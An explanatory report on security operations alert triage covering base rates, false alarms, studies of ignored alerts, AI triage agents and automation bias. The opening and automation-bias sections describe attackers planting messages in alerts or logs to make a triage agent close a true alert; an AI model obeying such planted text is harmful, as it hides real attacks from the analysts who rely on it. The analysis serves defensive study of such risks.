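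Separation helps less with triage, because a triage agent can do harm just by misclassifying an alert. An attacker's message could cause an agent like Microsoft's to close a true alert even if the agent can't run commands. A SOC could reduce this risk by letting the agent raise an alert's priority but not close it, though analysts would then have to read many more false alarms.

AI Now's advice is most convincing for systems such as power grids, where a wrong command could cause irreversible damage. An agent there could still search copies of the control software for flaws without a connection to the live equipment. If the same agent could both read outside messages and operate the equipment, safety would depend on the model resisting every attack, and no published test has shown that a model can do that.

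## Why most security alerts are false

Most alerts in a typical security operations center are about something harmless, mainly because attacks are very rare compared with ordinary activity. This is true even when nobody is causing false alarms on purpose.

### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and 20 of them are harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful events and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

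| | Harmful events | Harmless events | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 18 | 1,000 | 1,018 |
| No alert | 2 | 998,980 | 998,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18 of the 1,018 alerts are true, so the precision is about 1.8%. Checking all the alerts at ten minutes each takes about 170 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any detector:

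precision = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

As before, p is the base rate, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the share of all events that are both harmful and flagged, and the bottom is the share that are flagged. In the example, the fraction is 0.000018 ÷ (0.000018 + 0.001), or about 0.018.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about a small network with a few dozen users. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that affected ten records each, which gives the same base rate as the example. He concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be.

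The example shows why. If the detector caught every harmful event, its precision would rise only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Hours of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.8% | 170 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 15% | 20 |
| 0.0018% | 18 | 50% | 6 |

For half the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one in 55,000 harmless events. Axelsson compared published tests of detectors against a similar target. The best came close, but several had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

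The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that surprised Axelsson.

The term "false-positive rate" adds to the confusion because people use it for both the share of harmless events that trigger alerts and the share of alerts that are false. For the detector in the example, the first figure is 0.1% and the second is 98%. A vendor could correctly quote the first and an analyst the second.

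A second, independent piece of evidence can make an alert much more reliable. If another detector with the same error rates checked the 1,018 flagged events, it would flag about 16 of the 18 harmful ones and only one of the 1,000 harmless ones, so an event that both detectors flagged would have a 94% chance of being harmful. But in practice the two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, an administrator who runs an unusual script at three in the morning may well set off both.

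### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Since checking an alert costs money, it is worthwhile only if:

chance that the alert is true × loss avoided by looking > cost of looking

If investigating an alert costs $50 and the alert has a 1.8% chance of being real, investigating is worthwhile only when a real attack would cause an avoidable loss of more than about $2,800. For smaller losses, an analyst is right to ignore the alert. This is rational disregard, which means ignoring an alert because investigating it would cost more than it is likely to save.

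Rational disregard can justify ignoring an alert about an unwanted browser extension that would cost $200 to clean up, but not signs of a serious break-in. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. If checking alerts would prevent a loss that large, it is worth the expense even when only one alert in 98,000 is true.

Investigating an alert often prevents much less than the total loss, though. It achieves little if the attacker has already copied the data, or if a colleague is already investigating another alert about the same attack.

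The decision to check an alert should also be based on the chance that an alert of that kind is true. Suppose one detection rule produces 900 of the 1,018 alerts, only one of them true, and another produces the remaining 118, including 17 true ones. The loss avoided would have to exceed $45,000 to justify checking an alert from the first rule, but only about $350 for the second. An analyst who ignored all the alerts because 98% are false would be right to ignore those from the first rule but probably wrong to ignore those from the second.

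A SOC may also lack the time to check every alert that passes the test. Analysts then have to start with the alerts where a check is likely to prevent the most damage. Leaving the rest unchecked is not a mistake by the analysts, though the decision to hire so few of them may have been one.

Some ignored alerts will turn out to be true even if everyone follows the rule perfectly. So a bad outcome is weak evidence that the analyst decided badly, unless the analyst could have known that the alert was more likely to be true, or more serious, than most.

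*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) considers waiting before acting on an alert, as an alternative to acting at once or ignoring it. A second alert may arrive in the meantime and make the first much more convincing, but waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

The best-known figure for false alarms in security is 99%, which comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The paper surveyed 20 people working in SOCs and interviewed 21. The figure is one interviewee's estimate, but other researchers sometimes treat it as a measurement. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), for example, attributes it to "empirical studies". In the survey, one person said that 1 in 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

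In the interviews, analysts distinguished two kinds of "false" alert. Some are alerts that a tool should not have raised. In others, which one analyst called benign triggers, the detector correctly finds what its rule describes, but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java, including computers that the company has knowingly left that way because an old program needs the old version. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

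Both kinds are false alarms in the sense that nothing harmful happened, but they need different remedies. A vendor can correct a badly written rule for all its customers. Recognising a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation, which is often missing. One analyst described a burst of unfamiliar network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told the SOC about.

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the nine-person SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

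| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The precision of these alerts is at least 27% if failed attacks count as true alerts and 0.01% if they don't. A good reason to count them is that someone was trying to break in, but the centre's network had already blocked these attempts automatically, so analysts had nothing left to do.

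The centre caused many of the benign triggers itself. About 2.7 million came from security companies it worked with to test its defences, and another 2.6 million mostly reported that logging had failed.

All 1,114 alerts about successful attacks came from three attacks. In one of these, an intruder took over a database server and used it to attack other computers, causing 1,101 of the alerts. An analyst had to notice only one of the 1,101 to discover the intrusion. If the centre had paid $50 to examine each alert that it did not handle automatically, it would have spent about $400 million to find three attacks, so ignoring most of the alerts was reasonable.

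An alert from a specific rule is much more informative than the average alert. In another of the three attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. This raised only one of that day's 24,921 alerts, but the SOC still caught it. The SOC had written a rule for cryptocurrency mining after its network alerts missed an earlier case.

Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, so reducing false alarms would not have been enough to catch them. The figures come from one SOC, which is unusual because researchers from all over the world log in to its network. The study also left out alerts from security software on individual computers.

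### Alerts that nobody examines

Four surveys published in 2026 asked security staff how many alerts go unexamined. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports one by the research company Omdia. TechSpective and CIO Dive covered another by the Ponemon Institute for Crogl. Vectra AI (2026) published its own, and Techzine reported its figures on alerts. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes the fourth, by ViB for Prophet Security.

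| Paid for by | People surveyed | Alerts not investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 300 | 42% |
| Crogl | 649 | 63% |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 63% (described as "unaddressed") |
| Prophet Security | 250 | 28% |

All four companies sell products meant to help with this problem, so they benefit from making it look serious. Even so, many SOCs probably leave a large share of their alerts unexamined, since we would expect that from the arithmetic.

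The exact percentages mean less, partly because "investigate" seems to mean different things in different surveys. In Crogl's survey, the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to deal with them, and investigated 37%. Each person would have to investigate about 230 alerts a day, which allows about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. In Prophet Security's survey, the average investigation took 75 minutes.

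Microsoft's survey also put the share of false positives at 46%, far below the 99% in Alahmadi and colleagues' title. Respondents may have counted alerts about failed attacks or known software flaws as true, and they can't have known how many of the uninvestigated alerts were false.

In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. This doesn't prove that ignoring alerts is a mistake, because checking every ignored alert could cost more than the incident. A company that receives 500 alerts a day and ignores 28% of them ignores about 51,000 a year. At $50 each, checking them all would cost about $2.6 million, even if only one would have become an incident.

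There are some signs of improvement. Prophet Security's previous survey found that about 40% of alerts went uninvestigated, according to Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI*. Vectra AI's figure for daily alerts fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025. Different respondents could explain both changes.

Hiring enough analysts to read every alert is rarely realistic. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, calculates that reviewing 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 94 analysts.

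### How much better AI helps

Evidence from older detectors may not show whether a good enough AI could sort true alerts from false ones. ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this fairly directly. An agent receives one alert and can search the surrounding records, such as other activity by the same user, before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. All the agents in the main experiment used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

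The simplest of the five common agent designs in the test raised almost no false alarms. Its published scores imply that it escalated 134 true alerts and only one harmless one, a precision of over 99%. But it achieved that precision by closing 91 alerts that belonged to the attack.

Many of the misses happened when an agent's searches found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Agents made more errors when asked to check their own work. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65.

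AIDA, the researchers' own team of agents, needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 1.2% of harmless ones. But 18% of the alerts in the test belonged to the attack, far more than in most SOCs. The table applies the same error rates to lower shares of attack alerts.

| True alerts before triage | True alerts among those passed on |
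| --- | --- |
| 18% (ALERT-BENCH) | 95% |
| 1.8% (the worked example) | 60% |
| 0.008% (successful attacks at the supercomputing centre) | 0.6% |

In the worked example, AIDA would reduce the alerts analysts receive from 1,018 a day to about 29, of which 17 would be true. At the supercomputing centre, it would reduce about 25,000 alerts a day to about 300, but more than 99% of those would still be false unless failed attacks counted as true.

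Alerts in real SOCs may also be harder to judge than those in the benchmark. About 96% of the benchmark's harmless alerts came from three rules, and many just recorded an email login. An agent would probably find it much harder to dismiss a penetration test, which imitates an attack. The agent would need to know that the company had ordered the test. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents access to this kind of information, such as records of approved maintenance.

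Wei and colleagues tested a different team of agents on records from real SOCs and reported a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. Their definition of this rate is unclear. If it means the share of harmless alerts that the agents passed on, precision in the worked example would rise only to about 11%, even if the team kept every true alert.

AIDA's low miss rate comes mainly from two common kinds of alert, both about an attacker scanning a website. It missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two about an attacker gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but a SOC would not want to miss alerts like these. In a second scenario, where 20 of 337 alerts belonged to an attack, AIDA caught 19 and also forwarded two harmless ones.

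Careful instructions may explain much of the improvement. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, AIDA's investigating agent caught 50 on its own, as many as the full team of agents. Its instructions included warnings that closing a true alert is the worse mistake and that a search that finds nothing does not prove an alert harmless. The other agents mainly reduced false alarms, from five to one.

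Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies and found little evidence of how well AI triage keeps working in real SOCs. They also concluded that the base rate remains a primary cause of excessive alerts, more than two decades after Axelsson's paper. Newer models than GPT-4.1 will probably make fewer mistakes, but the rarer attacks are, the lower the false alarm rate must be for most alerts to be real.

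AI's largest effect may be to lower the cost of checking alerts. AIDA took about 13 seconds and 11 cents per alert. At that price, an alert with a 1.8% chance of being true is worth checking if doing so could avoid a loss of about $6. If each check cost $50, the avoidable loss would have to be $2,830. Almost every alert would therefore be worth an agent's check at AIDA's price, but analysts would still have to decide which of the agent's escalations to investigate themselves.

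## Ignoring alerts: what the experiments and field studies show

When most alerts are false, an analyst can reasonably leave many unchecked. But false alarms do further harm if they lead people to ignore alerts worth checking, or to respond too late. Most of the research on this was done outside security operations centres, in studies of students, air traffic controllers and people browsing the web.

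### Why people ignore alerts

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use the term disuse for the neglect or underuse of automation. They say false alarms are a common cause, often because designers forget the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses. Examples of disuse include an analyst ignoring a detector because it has been wrong so often, or a company switching the detector off.

The cry-wolf effect is a slower or rarer response to alerts after many false alarms. It can lead to disuse, but people also ignore alerts for reasons other than distrust. One is habituation, which *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines as "decreased response to repeated stimulation". Someone who has seen the same warning a hundred times may stop noticing it, even if it was true every time.

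Suppose an analyst closes an alert about an unusual login without investigating. There are at least four possible reasons:

| Reason | What happened | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disuse | The analyst no longer trusts the detector, although this alert was worth checking | Fewer false alarms |
| Habituation | The alert looked like hundreds of others, and the analyst hardly read it | Changing how alerts look |
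| Overload | The analyst would have checked it but had no time | More staff or fewer alerts |
| Rational disregard | Checking would have cost more than it was likely to save | Cheaper checks or higher precision |

To tell these apart, researchers need to know how many alerts were ignored, whether those alerts were true, and ideally what the analyst knew at the time.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance is acting when the system alerts, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. An analyst complies by investigating a laptop that the detector has flagged, and relies on the detector by leaving the other laptops alone. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If a detector never misses an attack, for example, an analyst can trust its silence no matter how many false alarms it raises.

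### Students with unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured the cry-wolf effect in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that combined thinking with hand control, and interrupted it with coloured lights and cockpit alarm sounds. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

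About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none.

The majority's strategy, called probability matching, works poorly if people can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose an analyst receives 100 alerts that look identical, and 25 of them are true. Each check costs $50, and checking a true alert avoids a loss of $1,000.

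| Strategy | Cost of checks | Loss avoided | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check all 100 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Check 25 at random | $1,250 | $6,250 | $5,000 |
| Check none | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Matching, which here means checking a random quarter of the alerts, loses three quarters of the benefit of checking them all. If the avoidable loss were only $100, checking none would be best, and matching would waste $625. An analyst with enough time should therefore check either all the alerts of a given kind or none of them, so checking a random quarter is not rational disregard.

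Real alerts are rarely identical, and an analyst who picks the most suspicious quarter can do much better than this. The experiment also didn't test true-alarm rates below 25%. In the previous section's example, only 1.8% of alerts were true, and we don't know whether analysts would match their response rate to a figure that low.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. After 20 practice rounds, each student did 80 rounds of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

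One group had no help with the gauge. A second had an aid that gave a spoken alert at every failure and raised no false alarms. The third group's aid also caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Seconds to report a failure that the aid had flagged | True alerts that students accepted |
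| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.91 (no alerts) | – |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 96% |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 | 93% |
| 32 misses | 0.37 | 100% |

Students whose aid raised false alarms still accepted 93% of its true alerts. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was mostly that students responded more slowly, probably because they checked the gauge before answering. The checking did not work very well, since they also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

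The students whose aid caught every failure were slower than those without an aid, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They scored 2.04 on d′, a standard measure of this ability on which zero means guessing. Students without an aid scored 3.03, and those whose aid missed failures scored 2.61.

False alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to the theory. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the ball strayed from its target before any failure or alert in each round. The error averaged 243 in the group with false alarms, 182 in the group with misses, and between 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance. Students whose aid raised false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert, but they seem to have kept looking at it.

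Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. False alarms are easy to notice, so the students may have come to see the aid as generally unreliable. The many alerts may have distracted them, or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses, but this probably doesn't carry over to security. The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, because the gauge was on the same screen. Nobody in a SOC can watch a million events a day in case the detector misses one. Misses are also more serious in security than they were in the experiment, because a missed attack can cost a company millions.

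Even in the laboratory, the result does not always hold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes experiments in which student pilots did a flying task while an alert system helped them watch for other aircraft. When the system raised more false alerts, the pilots complied less but flew better, and systems that missed more conflicts seemed to hurt performance. The size of Dixon and colleagues' effects is also uncertain, because each of their groups had about eight students. Of their findings, the delay after false alarms is the most likely to matter to a SOC.

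### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers use a system that raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The system is often wrong, and mistakes can kill people. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, expected to find a cry-wolf effect because earlier studies had found one in health care and in the monitoring of technical systems.

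A study of radar and alert records for 495 air traffic conflict alerts found that 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

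Counting only the unanswered alerts would have appeared to show a cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the same team's companion paper on five facilities, also found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often where false alerts were more common.

An earlier study for the US aviation regulator, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), similarly found that controllers did not respond to most alerts. Many of these alerts were so brief that either the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it had gone away on its own. When controllers did act, they usually did so before the alert.

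In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) call an air traffic control alert a nuisance alert if it is correct by the system's own rules but gives the controller no useful information, much like the benign triggers that SOC analysts describe. They estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low.

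Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers, and recommended better algorithms, but Wickens and colleagues saw no need for major changes to the algorithms. The study by Wickens and colleagues is the better evidence on desensitisation, because they checked whether the unanswered alerts were true. But it covered only about 100 alerts per facility, around half of them true, so it could have missed a small cry-wolf effect.

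This may not apply to security analysts, for two reasons. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, a far higher share than most SOCs can expect. Controllers also watch the aircraft on their own screens, so an alert is a second check on something they may already have seen, while an analyst usually doesn't know an attack is happening until a detector flags it. When conflicts were hard to picture, controllers relied more on the system's silence but complied less with its alerts, and analysts may well have the same difficulty picturing attacks most of the time.

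Still, the study is good evidence that a high false-alarm rate doesn't always make people ignore true alerts. The effect seems to depend on what else they can see.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers warn people about malware and about phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They also show a certificate warning when they cannot confirm a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just misconfigured the site or let its certificate expire.

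Security experts widely believed that people ignored all browser security warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this in *Alice in Warningland*, using data from 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome to count how often people clicked through to the site.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
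| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People were much more likely to heed malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always true, than certificate warnings, which are much more likely to be false alarms. This difference is equally consistent with the cry-wolf effect and with rational disregard, since clicking through a certificate warning on a familiar site may be sensible.

Earlier laboratory studies had found that 55% to 80% of people clicked through slightly older versions of the Firefox certificate warning. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting influenced them, for example because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how often people ignore warnings.

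Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a sign of technical skill, a plausible assumption that their study did not test.

The 37-point gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings is harder to explain. Part of it comes from repeat warnings, because Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site but clicked through to another on nine visits would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, so its figures left out warnings that people would probably have heeded. This omission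 could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

To find out how much the design mattered, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, showed different versions of the warning to randomly chosen Chrome users. People clicked through 67.9% of the standard warnings and 56.1% of those that copied Firefox's design. Each figure comes from more than 17,000 warnings. The experiment left out Firefox's final confirmation box. The researchers estimated that the design and this box together explained between a third and half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates.

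Adding a picture of a policeman to the warning or removing the human figure from the Firefox design had almost no effect. Requiring a second click deterred few people, since 98% of those who clicked once clicked again. The researchers suspected that the wording, the layout or the choice of default button had influenced people instead.

Google later redesigned the warning more thoroughly. According to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62% after the new version's release. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) also tried to help people understand the warning better, but did not succeed.

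So a new design can make many more people obey a warning without helping them judge whether it is true. For a browser this may be a good tradeoff, because turning back from a harmless site is usually a minor inconvenience, and losing visitors gives the site's owner a reason to fix the certificate. But an analyst has to investigate an alert to obey it, and a design that led analysts to investigate every false alarm would soon use up all their time.

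### When repetition is enough

Chrome users clicked through warnings about the most common certificate error, an untrusted issuer, more often and faster than warnings about other certificate errors. Untrusted issuers caused 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of those. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and people clicked through 57.4% of those. About half the clicks came within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers and within 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

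Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. It could also have a simpler explanation. A site with an untrusted issuer usually triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, while an expired certificate is more surprising.

Vance and colleagues studied repetition more directly by scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes while showing them warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight, but still declined over the week. It declined much less when the warning kept changing appearance, for example by gaining a symbol, turning red or wobbling on the screen.

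The researchers then ran a three-week experiment in which people installing apps on their phones saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw warnings with a changing design were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw the same design every time, according to Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*. Only the warnings' appearance changed, so a difference in precision can't explain the result.

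Habituated people can also miss new information. Vance and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants saw the same message many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A SOC has a similar problem when the alert for a serious attack has the same format and almost the same wording as the harmless alerts before it.

It is less clear that changing the design would help analysts, who may see more alerts in a day than a phone user sees permission warnings in a year. The test also lasted only three weeks, and analysts will do the job for years. A changing layout might even slow them down, because the facts they need would be in a new place each time.

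### Analysts and an AI assistant

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a large university's SOC, where two PhD students worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. The assistant searched the SOC's logs, looked up suspicious addresses and drafted a report on each alert, with a verdict and a recommendation. It could not change anything in the university's systems. Other experienced analysts could use it during the last four months.

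In the first four weeks, analysts put only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets (its records of alerts) through the assistant. Its information was correct but came as plain text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted. In the last four weeks, analysts used it for 47.9% of tickets.

The analysts' behavior in the early weeks looks like disuse without false alarms, because they avoided a tool whose answers were right but slow to verify. The researchers noticed a clear change in attitude after adding the screenshots. However, the analysts had handled only three tickets with the assistant before that, and they might have used it more anyway as they got to know it.

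The researchers compared the assistant's drafts with the reports that analysts finally filed on 108 tickets.

| What the analyst did | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| Reused the draft's text, fully or partly | 98 |
| Agreed with its verdict | 72 |
| Deleted its recommended action | 34 |
| Removed its stated uncertainty | 26 |
| Added or strengthened an action | 0 |

The analysts accepted the assistant's research much more readily than its advice. They deleted a recommended action in 34 of the 70 tickets that had one, or almost half. The deletions are only about a third of all tickets because in the other 38 the assistant had judged the alert harmless and recommended nothing.

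This does not show that the analysts were wrong. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 as harmless. Of those 26, 15 came from one rule about tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. A tunnel might be alarming on a company network, but university students set them up all the time. The analysts knew how common they were, and the assistant had no way to look that up.

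In seven other tickets, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. One was a clear mistake by the assistant, which confused an example in the alert's background information with something found on the computer. The researchers considered the other six judgement calls. In four of those six, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analyst had little left to do. Two further deletions removed actions that someone had already taken.

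It doesn't show that the analysts were right, either. All their changes to the recommendations were towards doing less. An overcautious assistant would produce this pattern, and so would analysts who wanted to close tickets quickly. An analyst who closes a fifteenth tunnel alert may have thought about it carefully or may have become habituated, and the ticket would look the same. An intruder who knows that the SOC sees tunnels every week could also use one.

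An analyst can reasonably remove the uncertainty from a report if they know something that resolves it. But a colleague might later need to know about the uncertainty. If a second alert arrives about the same computer, "harmless" gives the colleague less reason to look again than "probably harmless, but we could not identify the device".

Banstola and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the analysts had read the assistant's reasoning before deciding, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it. The sample has other limits:

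- Use was voluntary, so analysts may have chosen tickets that they expected the assistant to handle well.
- Only six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets.
- Most analysts at the SOC were students, and managers gave access only to the more experienced ones.
- The researchers had built the assistant themselves and kept changing it during the study.

The first of these probably makes the 98 reused drafts look better than they would in everyday use. Whether the analysts saved time, as they claimed, is also uncertain, because nobody had timed their work without the assistant. The count of deleted actions is more reliable as a description of what these analysts did, because it comes from the filed reports, which two researchers coded with very high agreement.

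The researchers suggest having independent analysts reanalyze some of the tickets. That would help, but 108 tickets are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Even if the analysts agreed with all 34 deletions, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. For a SOC that closes thousands of alerts a year, that could mean many ignored attacks.

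## Trusting alerts, and silence, too much

People sometimes ignore true alerts, but they also show automation bias, which means accepting automated judgements they should have checked. The judgement may be an alert or the absence of one.

### Acting on wrong alerts and missing what nobody flagged

An analyst who locks an employee's account because of a false alarm makes an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong alert. If an intruder copies files for a month and nobody looks because no alert appeared, that is an error of omission, which means missing something the system did not flag. When a triage agent wrongly labels an attack "harmless" and an analyst accepts the label, the error falls between the two, because the analyst follows wrong advice and misses the attack as a result.

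Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Experts are affected as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Teams show the bias too, so a second analyst who reads the same verdict may not be much of a safeguard.

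Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give an example of complacency in a user who knew the product well. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that this was "not a recommended use".

*Automation bias*, a 2011 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, examined the problem across several fields, with a focus on health care. It covered 74 papers, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, and concluded that the effect was fairly robust. However, it also noted that most research on clinical decision aids found better performance overall. The aids prevented many errors but also introduced some new ones.

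### Why better tools get less checking

A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes, but people are less likely to notice the ones it does make. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, describes this as a known effect of highly accurate automation.

An analyst who has checked 200 verdicts and found them all correct has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. When the tool then raises a false alert, the analyst will probably act on it, and when it misses an attack, the analyst probably won't be looking for one. A tool's high reliability therefore makes analysts less likely to catch its mistakes when they happen.

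The figures below are invented and compare two tools that each give 1,000 verdicts.

| Tool | Wrong verdicts | Share of wrong verdicts that people catch | Wrong verdicts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly accurate | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Very accurate | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The very accurate tool is better for ordinary work. But if an attacker found a way to cause a wrong verdict, for example by planting a message in a log, people would accept that verdict 40% of the time from the fairly accurate tool and 80% of the time from the very accurate one. A tool's record on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how much analysts should trust it when someone is trying to manipulate it.

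### Radiologists with a faulty assistant

Some of the clearest measurements of over-trust come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists responded to wrong suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale. The suggested rating was correct for all of the first 10, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

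| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. They still did much better than the beginners, but that difference almost disappeared when the suggestions were right. Similarly, junior analysts in a SOC who use a good triage agent may appear as capable as senior ones until the agent makes a mistake.

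The figures probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the readers' scores above what they would have been unaided. The researchers also chose the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Readers would then see fewer wrong suggestions but might trust each one more.

Those errors came from following a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of what happens when the AI misses a cancer. The median share of cancers readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the AI's silence seems to have affected both where they searched and what they concluded.

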